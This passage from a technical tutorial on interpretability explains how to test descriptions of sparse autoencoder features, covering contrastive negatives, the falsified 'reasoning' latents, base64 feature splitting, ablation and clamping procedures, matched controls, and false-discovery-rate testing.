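Embedding models mostly capture the topic of a text, so this search works best for features that respond to topics. For a feature that responds to a word ending or a punctuation mark, the closest texts by topic may contain nothing that looks like it. The tester can instead find the token on which the feature is most active, then search for texts where the feature is inactive on that same token.

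Ma and colleagues also write structured explanations made of separate components, because automatic explanations tend to leave out polysemanticity. They refine these explanations over several rounds with a tree-based method. Both changes improved the explanations in their tests.

Components help describe a neuron like the one in the first section, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A single phrase that covers all four, such as "text in various formats", would also cover most text on the internet. With four components, the tester can measure sensitivity separately for each one and choose close negatives to match, such as Japanese text for the Korean component. Precision is still measured for the whole list, and adding a component can only raise it, so the tester should check each new component on inputs that weren't used to come up with it.

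### Contrastive labels for images

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiderweb neuron that gets labelled "spider" and a carton neuron that gets labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons. The paper builds on FALCON, an earlier method that extracts labels separately from strongly and weakly activating images and deletes any label that appears in both lists. Bouanani and colleagues object that a deleted label can be partly right, and that removing it then makes the description worse. In the FALCON study, only about 20% of neurons met the criteria for being explainable, and the study went on to examine groups of neurons.

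For each of the images x⁺ that activate a neuron most strongly, Bouanani and colleagues look for a contrastive partner x⁻:

x⁻ = the image most similar to x⁺ among all images with a(x) < μ

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and μ is its mean activation over the dataset. This condition is weaker than requiring the neuron to be inactive, because a neuron that is moderately active on most images could still be fairly active on x⁻. A tester who wants true close negatives should therefore use the stated activation threshold instead of the mean.

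They use the pairs in two ways. They show both sets of images to a vision-language model and ask what is present in the first set but absent from the second. They also use the pairs to choose among candidate labels, by removing from each activating image's vector part of what it shares with its partner:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

φ(x) is the embedding of an image, scaled to length 1, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much to remove. Suppose "carton" and "cat" are directions at right angles, and the embedding of a cat in a carton is 0.6 × carton + 0.8 × cat. Its closest label is "cat". The partner is a picture of a cat without a carton, so the dot product is 0.8. With γ = 0.5, the subtraction removes 0.4 of the cat direction and leaves 0.6 × carton + 0.4 × cat, which is closer to "carton". When the two directions overlap, the subtraction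 also removes some of "carton", so γ = 1 isn't always best.

Bouanani and colleagues report that contrastive labels are more specific and more faithful than those from existing methods, including in a case study on images of skin lesions. One of their measures is whether images generated from the label activate the neuron more than random images do. This measure can miss the error they started with, such as labeling a neuron "spider" when it responds to webs, because an image generator asked for a spider may well draw a web too. Asking for "a spider on a bare table" would be a better test.

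Close negatives don't always help a model write labels. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, compared several kinds of negative example on three image datasets. GPT-4.1 wrote a label from activating and contrasting images, then used the label to predict which new images would activate the feature. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Chance level is 50%.

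| Negatives shown to the labelling model | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Nearest real images (better of two methods) | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Generated images differing in the target concept | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Using the nearest real images as negatives gave worse labels than using no negatives. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images that differ in only one concept are rare. The labelling model may therefore base its label on some other difference between the two sets. Generated images worked best for faces, where the generator can remove a hat or glasses, but it's unclear what should replace the water in a satellite image of open water.

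It seems unlikely that the labels were better and the scoring failed to reward them for excluding look-alikes. A label that was merely narrower should have gained precision, but precision fell along with recall on all three datasets.

These results apply to using close negatives as examples when writing a label. Using them to test a label is less risky, because an image that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature is evidence against the label, whatever else the image contains. It is reasonable to write the label using random negatives and then test it on close ones.

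### Selecting "reasoning" features

The most thorough use of look-alike inputs so far concerns reasoning. Many language models can write intermediate steps before they answer, and several groups have looked for SAE latents that represent this process. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that amplifying such latents improved results on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. But reasoning text also contains words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent could respond to these words alone.

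*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, the published version of *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, sets three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not respond to other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning. Its activation must stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

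The researchers began with the first condition. They took 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from the Pile, all cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on reasoning − mean activation on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers took the top 100 latents as candidates and repeated this in 22 configurations, most of which combine a model, a layer and one of two reasoning datasets. In the 14 main configurations, which cover two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

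By the usual conventions these are medium to large effects, but activations on reasoning text and other text still overlap a lot. If activations are normally distributed, d = 0.8 means that a random reasoning text activates the latent more than a random other text 71% of the time. In one configuration, the researchers also ranked latents by this percentage, and the top 100 averaged 67%. So most of the candidates weren't very good at detecting reasoning, even before they were tested on inputs designed to fool them.

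Texts from the Pile are effectively random negatives, so a latent for first-person planning or mathematical vocabulary could also rank highly. A closer comparison would use other first-person text or direct answers to the same questions.

### Token injection

The researchers tested the second condition, which concerns cues, by injecting tokens. For each candidate, they found the single tokens, pairs and triples with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts, then added a few of these to texts from the Pile. They used eight versions, including one that put three tokens at the beginning, one that scattered them through the text, and others that inserted pairs or triples. They compared 500 texts with added tokens to 500 without, again using Cohen's d, and classified each latent by the version with the largest effect.

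The table shows the published counts summed across the 14 main configurations. It covers 1,400 candidates, counting a latent twice if it was selected on both datasets.

| Effect of the added tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

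The abstract reports 45% to 90% of candidates "activating" after the injection across 22 configurations, but that range comes from the 14 main configurations. Across all 22, the range is 43% to 96%. These figures include small effects, for which "activating" is too strong a word because the test measures a shift in the average, not whether the activation crosses a threshold. With d = 0.2, a text with the added tokens has a higher activation than one without them only about 56% of the time.

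Large effects are much harder to dismiss, but their frequency varies between models. In the two Gemma 2 models tested separately, only 4% of candidates showed a large effect. The conclusion that most "reasoning" latents respond strongly to individual tokens therefore holds for some of these models but not others.

Choosing the best of eight versions makes the effects look larger than they are. With 500 texts in each group, though, chance would push fewer than 1% of latents above 0.2, so this explains little of the result. A bigger problem is that the researchers don't describe a control with unrelated tokens. In the one configuration where they compared the versions, adding tokens at the beginning had the largest effect for about 70% of latents. Adding any three unrelated tokens there might have some effect, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

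Even a large effect shows only that a latent can be strongly active without reasoning, so reasoning isn't a necessary condition. The latent might also be active without those tokens, since it could respond to reasoning as well. To find out, a tester would have to remove the tokens from real reasoning and check whether the latent stays active.

### Generated counterexamples

The researchers then looked at latents on which the added tokens had a negligible effect, taking at most 20 from each configuration. For each latent, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and texts that activated it most strongly, and asked what pattern the latent might be detecting. In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that had this pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning of strongly activating texts.

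A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than 50% of the latent's highest activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then classified the latent using all the evidence.

Latent 13118 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical case, was strongly active on a text that multiplies 63 by 400 in two steps, first by 4 and then by 100. According to Gemini's interpretation, the latent detects language about handling parts one at a time, such as "separately" and "individually". It was also strongly active on instructions for packing china and ironing a shirt, but nearly inactive on a reworded calculation of the time between half past ten and noon.

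None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations counted as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini gave a high-confidence verdict against 236 of them. Another 126 tests in other configurations, some probably on the same latents, also found no genuine reasoning features. The counterexamples weren't hard to find. The researchers report the number of rounds for 153 latents, and three-quarters of these were finished within two rounds, which means at least three of the first ten texts of each kind had worked as counterexamples.

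### What the absence of reasoning features shows

The result depends on what counts as reasoning. One of the counterexamples for latent 14872 begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." The narrator then looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre is low. The study classifies this as text without reasoning because it is about a physical task. Many people would call it practical reasoning, and by their definition the latent's activation there isn't an error. The examples about packing china are more convincing counterexamples, since they mostly list actions.

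Some of the paraphrases are open to a similar objection. One replaces the step-by-step multiplication with general remarks about shortcuts for large numbers, which keeps the topic but loses the calculation. Others keep the calculation, such as a reworded problem about sharing four bananas between two friends, which still includes dividing 4 by 2 to get 2. The latent stays nearly inactive on that one too. The researchers don't report asking people to check which paraphrases preserved the reasoning, and Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final classification.

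A targeted search shows that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 texts in a large corpus, of which 950 contain reasoning and 50 are instructions for chores written in the same style. Its precision for "reasoning" is 95%, yet a language model could easily write three counterexamples. To measure precision, the tester would need a random sample of activating texts. The counterexamples are enough to reject "active only on reasoning" as a strict rule, and they suggest a better description to test.

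The study's main experiments also lacked a positive control, which would be a run of the procedure on a feature that ought to pass. Without one, we can't tell whether the 248 latents failed because none of them track reasoning, or because almost any latent would fail. The Golden Gate Bridge latent would be a good choice. The tester could look for texts about other bridges that activate it strongly, and for references to the Golden Gate Bridge that leave it inactive. If the procedure rejected that latent too, its rejection of the other 248 would be much weaker evidence that they don't track reasoning.

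With no successes in 248 tests, probably fewer than about 1.2% of the candidates are genuine features, if the tests are independent and never reject a genuine feature. If the tests reject half of the genuine features, the limit doubles to 2.4%. Both figures apply only to single latents that were active on 64-token texts, which are too short for most multi-step arguments. The researchers also note that reasoning could be spread across many latents, or that one latent could respond to both cues and reasoning.

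Another result in the study supports its main conclusion without relying on Gemini's judgement. In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents. Chance alone would give fewer than one, but a latent that tracked reasoning in general should usually appear in both lists.

The researchers also explain mathematically why SAEs might prefer cues. They write the model's activation on a reasoning text as

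h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and g is random variation spread over k − 1 other directions. With an idealised dictionary that has one latent for each direction, the sparsity penalty λ reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2. The cue keeps an activation of 0.9. The variation has a typical size of 0.1 in each direction if there are 100 of them, and the SAE recovers about 15% of its squared length. With 900 directions it recovers less than 0.1%.

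The calculation is correct, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is that all reasoning texts share a direction for the cue and none for the rest of the reasoning. If the rest of the reasoning also had a shared direction, the SAE would keep that too. The researchers present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

They also amplified three of the candidates in Gemma 3 12B. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The drops are therefore little evidence of what the latents respond to, and they don't contradict Galichin and colleagues, who used a different model and a different method of picking features.

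### Finding neighbouring features

Other features in the dictionary are a good source of close negatives. If an input activates a neighbouring feature but not the feature under test, the two features respond differently to something in that input, and the description should identify it.

One way to find similar latents is to compare their decoder columns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. This finds latents that add similar things to the reconstruction. The encoder determines when a latent is active, so its rows are worth comparing too.

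The other is to look for co-activation, meaning that two latents tend to be active on the same tokens. A standard measure is coverage:

coverage of B by A = (tokens where A and B are both active) / (tokens where B is active)

If A and B were unrelated, we would expect the coverage to equal the share of all tokens on which A is active. If A is active on 0.1% of tokens and covers 40% of B's activations, the coverage is 400 times what we would expect by chance. But if A is active on 40% of tokens, the same coverage is no higher than chance.

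Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that coverage can pair unrelated latents. One of their latents, which has no recognisable meaning, is active on 20% of tokens and has perfect coverage of most of the latents they could interpret. Another is mainly active on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It covers two latents for narrower kinds of time expression, but also a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is only weakly active on the political words, so a higher threshold would have separated the two latents.

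These examples come from an SAE that keeps some latents inactive unless an assigned parent is active, which makes high coverage easier to get. But Cao and colleagues report similar mismatches in other kinds of SAE, and they recommend checking directions as well as coverage. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the narrower latent is active, and measure how closely each latent's decoder column aligns with the probe. The pair's score is the lower of the two values, which is high for the narrower time latents and low for the political one.

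Co-activation counts can also miss neighbouring features. The two Arabic latents that respond to the first and last tokens of a split character are never active on the same token of that character, so a count by token would show no overlap. Counting by character or passage would reveal it. Feature absorption causes a similar problem, because the general latent is inactive exactly where the specific one is active in its place.

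Once the tester has a short list of neighbours, they run each one and the original feature on the same inputs. Lists of top activations aren't enough for this comparison, because they usually show different texts for each latent. The tester can then sort tokens by whether both latents are active, only one, or neither, and read a sample from each group. The two groups where only one is active are the most useful, because any description that fits both latents leaves out whatever separates these groups.

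### The three base64 features

Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of encoding binary data as text, in a dictionary of 512 latents, and three in a dictionary of 4,096 for the same layer. "Base64" describes all three, so the researchers had to work out how the three differed.

Two of the latents were fairly easy to separate by looking at the tokens they respond to. One responds mostly to letters in base64 strings and the other mostly to digits. They have similar effects on the model's next-token predictions, except that the digit latent doesn't make another digit more likely. This is probably because the tokenizer tends to merge neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit rarely follows a digit token.

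The third latent was harder to distinguish because its tokens look much like those of the other two. Bricken and colleagues found the difference by decoding the strings. The third latent responds to base64 that decodes to plain text rather than to something like an image or a cryptographic key. This isn't apparent from the activating examples, since "VGhl" looks no more like English than "1Ojl" does, though it decodes to "The".

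The model doesn't have to decode anything to tell these strings apart. Base64 turns every three bytes of data into four characters, each of which stands for six bits. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, every byte starts with a 0. Each of the first three characters in a group of four contains one of these zeros, which halves the number of characters that can appear in that position. The first character, for example, can only be a capital letter or a lowercase letter from a to f. Random data would meet all three restrictions in 1 out of 8 groups, and in 1 out of 512 sets of three groups. A model could learn this pattern from character frequencies, so "base64 that decodes to plain text" is a good description of the inputs but not evidence that the model decodes them.

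The tester can check the descriptions with a factorial design like the one used for code errors, varying the type of token (letter or digit) and the type of data the string encodes (English text or random bytes).

| Token | Data behind the string | Letter latent | Digit latent | Plain-text latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Random bytes | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Digit | Random bytes | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
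| Letter | English text | Unclear | Inactive | Active |
| Digit | English text | Inactive | Unclear | Active |

These results are predictions from the short descriptions, not measurements. We can't determine the two unclear cells from the descriptions. If the letter latent is inactive on letters from encoded English, its description needs an exception, and the plain-text latent is probably active there instead. If both are active, they overlap and the exception is unnecessary. Hexadecimal strings would make good close negatives for all three latents, since they also consist of letters and digits but have a latent of their own.

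### Why features split

Bricken and colleagues call this pattern feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. We can see why it happens from a simplified version of the base64 case. Suppose the model represents base64 letters as f + g₁ and base64 digits as f + g₂. Here f is the direction for base64 in general and has length 1, while g₁ and g₂ are the differences and have length 0.5. All three are at right angles, and letters and digits are equally common. With decoder columns of length 1, the SAE has three main options:

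| What the SAE learns | Squared error per token | Total activation per token |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for the average of the two | 0.125 | 1.06 |
| One latent for base64 and one for each difference | 0 | 1.50 |
| One latent for base64 letters and one for base64 digits | 0 | 1.12 |

A small dictionary may have room only for the first option. A larger one can remove the error through either the second option or splitting. A reader might prefer the second option, in which "base64" keeps its own latent, but it requires two latents to be active on every token. Splitting has a lower total activation and therefore a lower sparsity penalty.

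In this example, the cosine similarity between the two split latents is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so a search by decoder column would find the pair easily. But a search by token-level co-activation would miss it, because no token is both a letter and a digit. Testers therefore need both searches to find latents that come from a split.

Splitting also changes which description is right. "Base64" may describe the latent in the small dictionary well, but it is too broad for each of the three latents in the larger one. A tester who measures only precision would still accept "base64" for all three, since nearly everything that activates them is base64.

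## Testing what the model does without the feature

We could correctly describe what activates each of the three base64 latents and still not know what the model does with them. The model might depend on the plain-text latent to predict the next character, or it might hardly use that latent. Feature ablation can help us find out which.

Templeton and colleagues treat these as separate claims about a feature. One is that the concept is present when the feature is active, and the other is that changing the feature changes the output in a relevant way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, also separates steering a model with a feature from showing that the model itself relies on it. For a feature that seems to represent positive sentiment, the claims and tests could look like this:

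| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on positive text | Compare its activations on positive and negative reviews |
| Raising the feature makes the output more positive | Set it to a high value and read what the model writes |
| The model relies on the feature to judge sentiment | Remove it where it is active and see whether the model's judgement changes |

A report should state which of these claims its evidence supports. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, has useful labels for this. It calls a latent a "candidate" when its activation correlates with a concept, "validated" when it also passes tests against matched controls, and "causal" only when it passes intervention tests as well.

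### The ablation procedure

To ablate an SAE latent i on one input, the tester does the following:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and record the activation vector x at each token.
2. Encode x to get the latents' activations z, decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and save the error e = x − x̂.
3. Replace z_i with a chosen value r, such as zero, and decode again.
4. Add e back and run the rest of the model from there.
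5. Compare the output with the output of a normal run, then repeat the procedure with control latents.

Only latent i has changed, so the new vector is

x′ = x + (r − z_i) d_i

where d_i is column i of the decoder. If r = 0, this subtracts the latent's own contribution, z_i d_i, and leaves everything else in place.

Adding the SAE's reconstruction error back matters because the error can be much larger than the change made by the ablation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with a normalised squared error of 0.21, so the missing part had roughly 46% of the length of x (√0.21 ≈ 0.46). Ablating their main set of latents removed only 5.7% of the length of x. Without the error term, the SAE's poor reconstruction could have caused most of the change in output.

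Another mistake is to erase everything in x that points along d_i. Suppose latent i has activation 1, and a neighbouring latent has activation 2 and a decoder column with cosine similarity 0.8 to d_i. Erasing the direction removes 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 units, of which 1.6 come from the neighbour. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) switched from erasing the whole direction to subtracting only the feature's own contribution.

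The tester also needs a measure of the output. Many studies use indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", and a common measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It can reveal a small effect that doesn't change the model's answer.

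### Choosing the replacement value

The three usual replacement values answer different questions, and each can mislead:

| Replacement | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the feature were inactive? | If the feature is active on nearly every input, the model has rarely operated without it and may fail for unrelated reasons |
| Mean over a dataset | What if the feature said nothing specific about this input? | A feature that is always 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, a value it never takes, and inputs where it was inactive now have it switched on |
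| Value on a paired input | What if the input had differed in this one respect? | The test can't detect anything that the two inputs share |

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests which features contain knowledge about cities by swapping feature values between paired inputs. If a set of features contains the knowledge that Toronto is in Canada, giving those features the values they have for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan. A feature that represents "city" would have about the same value for both, so swapping it would have little effect even if the model depends on it.

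Any replacement can also put the model in an internal state that no real input produces. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied steering, which adds a multiple of a decoder column. They found that the typical edit lay almost entirely outside the range of variation among the activations they observed. But each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary along at most ten dimensions of a space with thousands, so almost any edit would lie outside that range.

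A more direct approach is to check the model for damage after the edit. On a task with True or False answers, Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that the model still gave one of the two. They also measured how much the whole distribution over next tokens had changed, and found a modest KL divergence of 0.11 nats. Neither check proves that the state was natural, but a model that had broken down would probably have failed at least one of them.

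### Choosing control features

Removing any active feature can change the output a little, so an effect is informative only when compared with the effects of removing control features. The best control is a feature that is active at the same token and whose ablation changes x by the same amount. That amount is the feature's activation times the length of its decoder column. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives each feature three controls matched on mean activation. It also selects features on one part of the data and tests them on another.

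A random set with the same number of latents is a weak control because most latents are inactive at any given token. If 100 of 16,384 latents are active, a random set of 16 contains an average of 0.1 active ones, so ablating it usually changes nothing. Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating random sets flipped 1% of answers, which is about what we would expect from an intervention that has almost no effect on the model's activations.

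### When other features carry the same information

If an ablation has no effect, the model may not use the feature, or it may have the same information elsewhere. Suppose two latents always have the same activation and the model needs only one of them. Ablating either one alone doesn't affect the output, but ablating both does. The same problem arises when either of two input properties is enough to activate a feature, and the solution here is similar, which is to ablate each latent separately and then both together.

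In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 IOI prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Latent 17,491, which Neuronpedia labels "cryptographic keys", had an average activation of 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes. From these figures alone, a plausible explanation is that the model confused house keys with encryption keys, and that this caused the failures.

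Ablating the latent on the 45 prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two. The failures therefore didn't depend on this latent alone. The paper concludes that the latent is not "a sufficient cause", but removing a feature tests whether it is necessary. Testing sufficiency would require setting the latent to about 10 on prompts with other objects and checking whether the model starts to fail.

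The confusion about keys might still be real. Nine other latents separated failures from successes almost as well (Cohen's d between 2.66 and 2.90, compared with 2.93 for latent 17,491). Some of them may carry the same information, so the next step would be to ablate all ten together.

Ablating a large group of features can also be misleading, because their effects can cancel out, leaving a small total effect even if the individual effects are large. Tiwari and colleagues found that the share of flipped answers rose until they had removed about 96 latents, then fell because the additional latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

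### The tests of Makelov, Lange and Nanda

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gave an early formal statement of necessity and sufficiency for a model's behaviour. Its first tests apply to a whole dictionary. Let a be the activation vector in some part of the model, â the SAE's reconstruction, and ā the average of a over the task's prompts.

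Sufficiency: replace a with â

Necessity: replace a with ā + (a − â)

The sufficiency test replaces the activation a with the SAE's reconstruction of it. The necessity test subtracts that reconstruction from a, then adds the average activation ā to keep the vector close to its normal range. If the SAE captures everything the task needs, the necessity test should hurt task performance as much as replacing a with ā.

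Suppose the logit difference is normally 3.0 and falls to 0.5 with ā, to 2.4 with â, and to 1.0 when the reconstruction is deleted. The SAE then preserves 2.4 / 3.0 = 80% of the logit difference, and deleting its reconstruction causes (3.0 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 80% of the drop that ā causes.

Makelov and colleagues applied these tests to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. As a benchmark, they built a dictionary from labels for the two names and their order. SAEs trained on IOI prompts did significantly worse than the benchmark, and SAEs trained on general web text did even worse.

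To connect these tests to descriptions, they found the description of each latent, in terms of names and positions, that best predicted when it was active. In the SAEs trained on IOI prompts, keeping the latents whose descriptions had an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. This suggests that latents with accurate input descriptions also tend to matter for the model's performance, but it doesn't show which individual latents do.

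The results for editing one attribute at a time, such as changing the name of the indirect object, were less encouraging. With the SAEs trained on web text, edits often had no noticeable effect until they changed 32 or more latents. These SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on IOI prompts with their decoder columns frozen at random values. Makelov and colleagues hadn't tuned their SAEs extensively, though, and *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* disputes their pessimistic conclusion about control.

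They also found a concept that the model used but the SAEs mostly missed. In one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, the names of the subject and the indirect object affected the output by similar amounts. But the SAEs learned many latents for individual indirect objects and few for individual subjects. When the researchers weakened the signal for the indirect object, more subject latents appeared. So a model may still use a concept even if ablating every latent in a dictionary has no effect.

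### Clamping the code-error feature

Clamping sets a feature to a chosen high or low value, including on inputs where it is normally inactive. Templeton and colleagues had tested which inputs activate their code-error latent, and pointed out that these tests didn't show any effect on the model. They therefore clamped it in three further experiments:

| Code in the prompt | Clamped value | What the model wrote |
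|---|---|---|
| No bug | Large and positive | An error message for an error that didn't exist |
| A bug | Large and negative | The output that the code would have given without the bug |
| A bug, then the symbol that starts a new line of code | Large and negative | A corrected version of the code |

The first result shows that the latent can make the model predict an error, but not that the model relies on it when processing a real bug, because the model may use other latents instead. The two results with negative values come closer to testing reliance, but a ReLU latent is never negative, so the model was in a state it never reaches on its own. The simplest test would be to set the latent to zero on buggy code and compare the result with matched controls. Templeton and colleagues also warn that the corrected code depended on the details of the prompt.

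Clamping their addition latent on code without addition made the model respond as if the code added numbers. The latent was also among the ten with the strongest estimated effects when the model ran a block of code that did involve addition. The second result is better evidence that the model uses the latent, because the latent was at its ordinary value.

### Testing many features without too many false discoveries

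A tester who ablates many features will find some effects by chance. Testing 89 features that do nothing at the usual 5% significance level would produce about four false positives on average. Khera uses a sequential test to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features reported.

For each feature, the test keeps a running score called an e-process, based on paired runs with and without an ablation. In a simple version, the tester starts with a score of 1 and, on each prompt, bets half the current score that ablating the feature will do more damage than ablating a control. A win multiplies the score by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the feature is no more important than the control, each outcome has a 50% chance, so the expected multiplier is 1 and the score doesn't tend to grow. A high score is therefore evidence that the feature matters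 more than the control. This evidence remains valid even if the tester checks the score after every prompt and stops as soon as it looks convincing, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

To report features from a set of K, the e-BH procedure ranks their scores and finds the largest k for which the kth-highest score is at least

K / (αk)

where α is the target false discovery rate. It then reports the top k features. With K = 89 and α = 0.05, a single feature would need a score of 1,780, but six features could pass together if each scored at least 297. In the simple betting version, this would take 19 wins in a row for a single feature or 15 for each of the six.

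Khera's test found six of 89 candidate features for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and five of the six had published interpretations that matched the task. In an artificial task with known answers, the test made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it was better at finding features with larger effects. It may therefore have missed features with small effects among the other 83 candidates, so we can't conclude that the model works without those 83.

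Khera compared the test with Model-X knockoffs, which found no features in the same data. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations with one another, and the method reports a feature only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy does. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposed using knockoffs on SAEs because interpretability researchers often test thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. The comparison doesn't show which test works better for its purpose, because knockoffs test whether a feature's activation predicts the outcome, while Khera tests what happens when the feature is removed.

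### When activation doesn't predict effect

Researchers often rank latents by how well their activations predict a behaviour, then ablate or steer with the top ones. Guo and colleagues show that this can select the wrong latents. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the results because it shows the contrast clearly.

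They also prove that activations alone can't generally settle the question. Suppose two latents always have equal activations, and the output equals the second one. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. The ordinary data would look the same if the model used only the first, so we couldn't tell from that data which one to ablate.

We can estimate the effect if we have access to the model's internals. The gradient g measures how the output would respond to a small change in x. For a latent with activation z_i, the estimated effect of setting it to zero at one token is

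change in output ≈ −z_i (d_i · g)

If the activation is 3 and d_i · g is 0.02, ablation should lower the output by about 0.06. Summing these estimates over all tokens gives the total, and a single backward pass is enough to compute them for every latent.

In tests on four models, this estimate correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe that read only the last token were correct in 17% to 35%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and many of the latents were never active at the last token. But the gradient estimate was also better at identifying the latent with the largest steering effect. Guo and colleagues found that latent in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task using the estimate, and in three using the original ranking.

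The estimate is accurate for small changes and often for ordinary ablations. It was inaccurate for most latents when the researchers steered at five times the maximum activation, so it can't replace a direct test of strong clamping.

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap for a probe that reads truth or falsehood from Gemma's activations. They ranked latents by how closely their decoder columns aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. Ablating latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed, compared with 6% for latents that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe. When they ranked the latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%.

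### Describing a feature by its outputs

Out of 800 statements, ablating the latents changed 86 answers from True to False and only four from False to True. The model had been told to answer deceptively, and removing the latents didn't make its answers more accurate. These results suggest that "makes the answer True more likely" describes the latents' effect better than "truth" or "honesty" does.

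Researchers can also look for such descriptions in the model's weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a latent's decoder column by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores. The latent most directly promotes the highest-scoring tokens. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, these include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". They can make a similar list of input tokens by comparing the latent's encoder row with the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.

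In Llama-3.1-8B, the input lists were most coherent in early layers and the output lists in late ones. So it may be possible to describe an early latent clearly by its inputs but not its outputs, and a late latent by its outputs but not its inputs. The latent that promotes words about reputation can also be described clearly only by its outputs.

Liu and Deng tested the output lists by ablating 100 latents per layer, each on the input that activated it most. The score of the latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control latents. This confirms that the direct effect of the decoder column persists through the later layers. A latent's usual effect is probably smaller, because the tests used its strongest activation.

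Some latents have no coherent list of output tokens because they mainly affect attention, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones. Liu and Deng identified such latents from the weights of the next layer, then ablated them and measured the change in attention. The median change was 43 to 2,161 times that of a control for latents that affect what a token attends to, and 9 to 37 times for latents that affect how much attention a token receives. They matched the controls on the length of the decoder column but not on activation, so some of the difference may come from larger edits. Still, a tester who measured only the next token could easily miss what these latents do.

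A report can describe both what activates a latent and how the latent affects the model's output, but each description needs its own evidence. For example, if a report describes a latent as "active on errors in code, and makes error messages more likely", the first claim needs the input tests from the earlier sections and the second needs ablation or clamping.

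## Checking the description with scores and automated investigators

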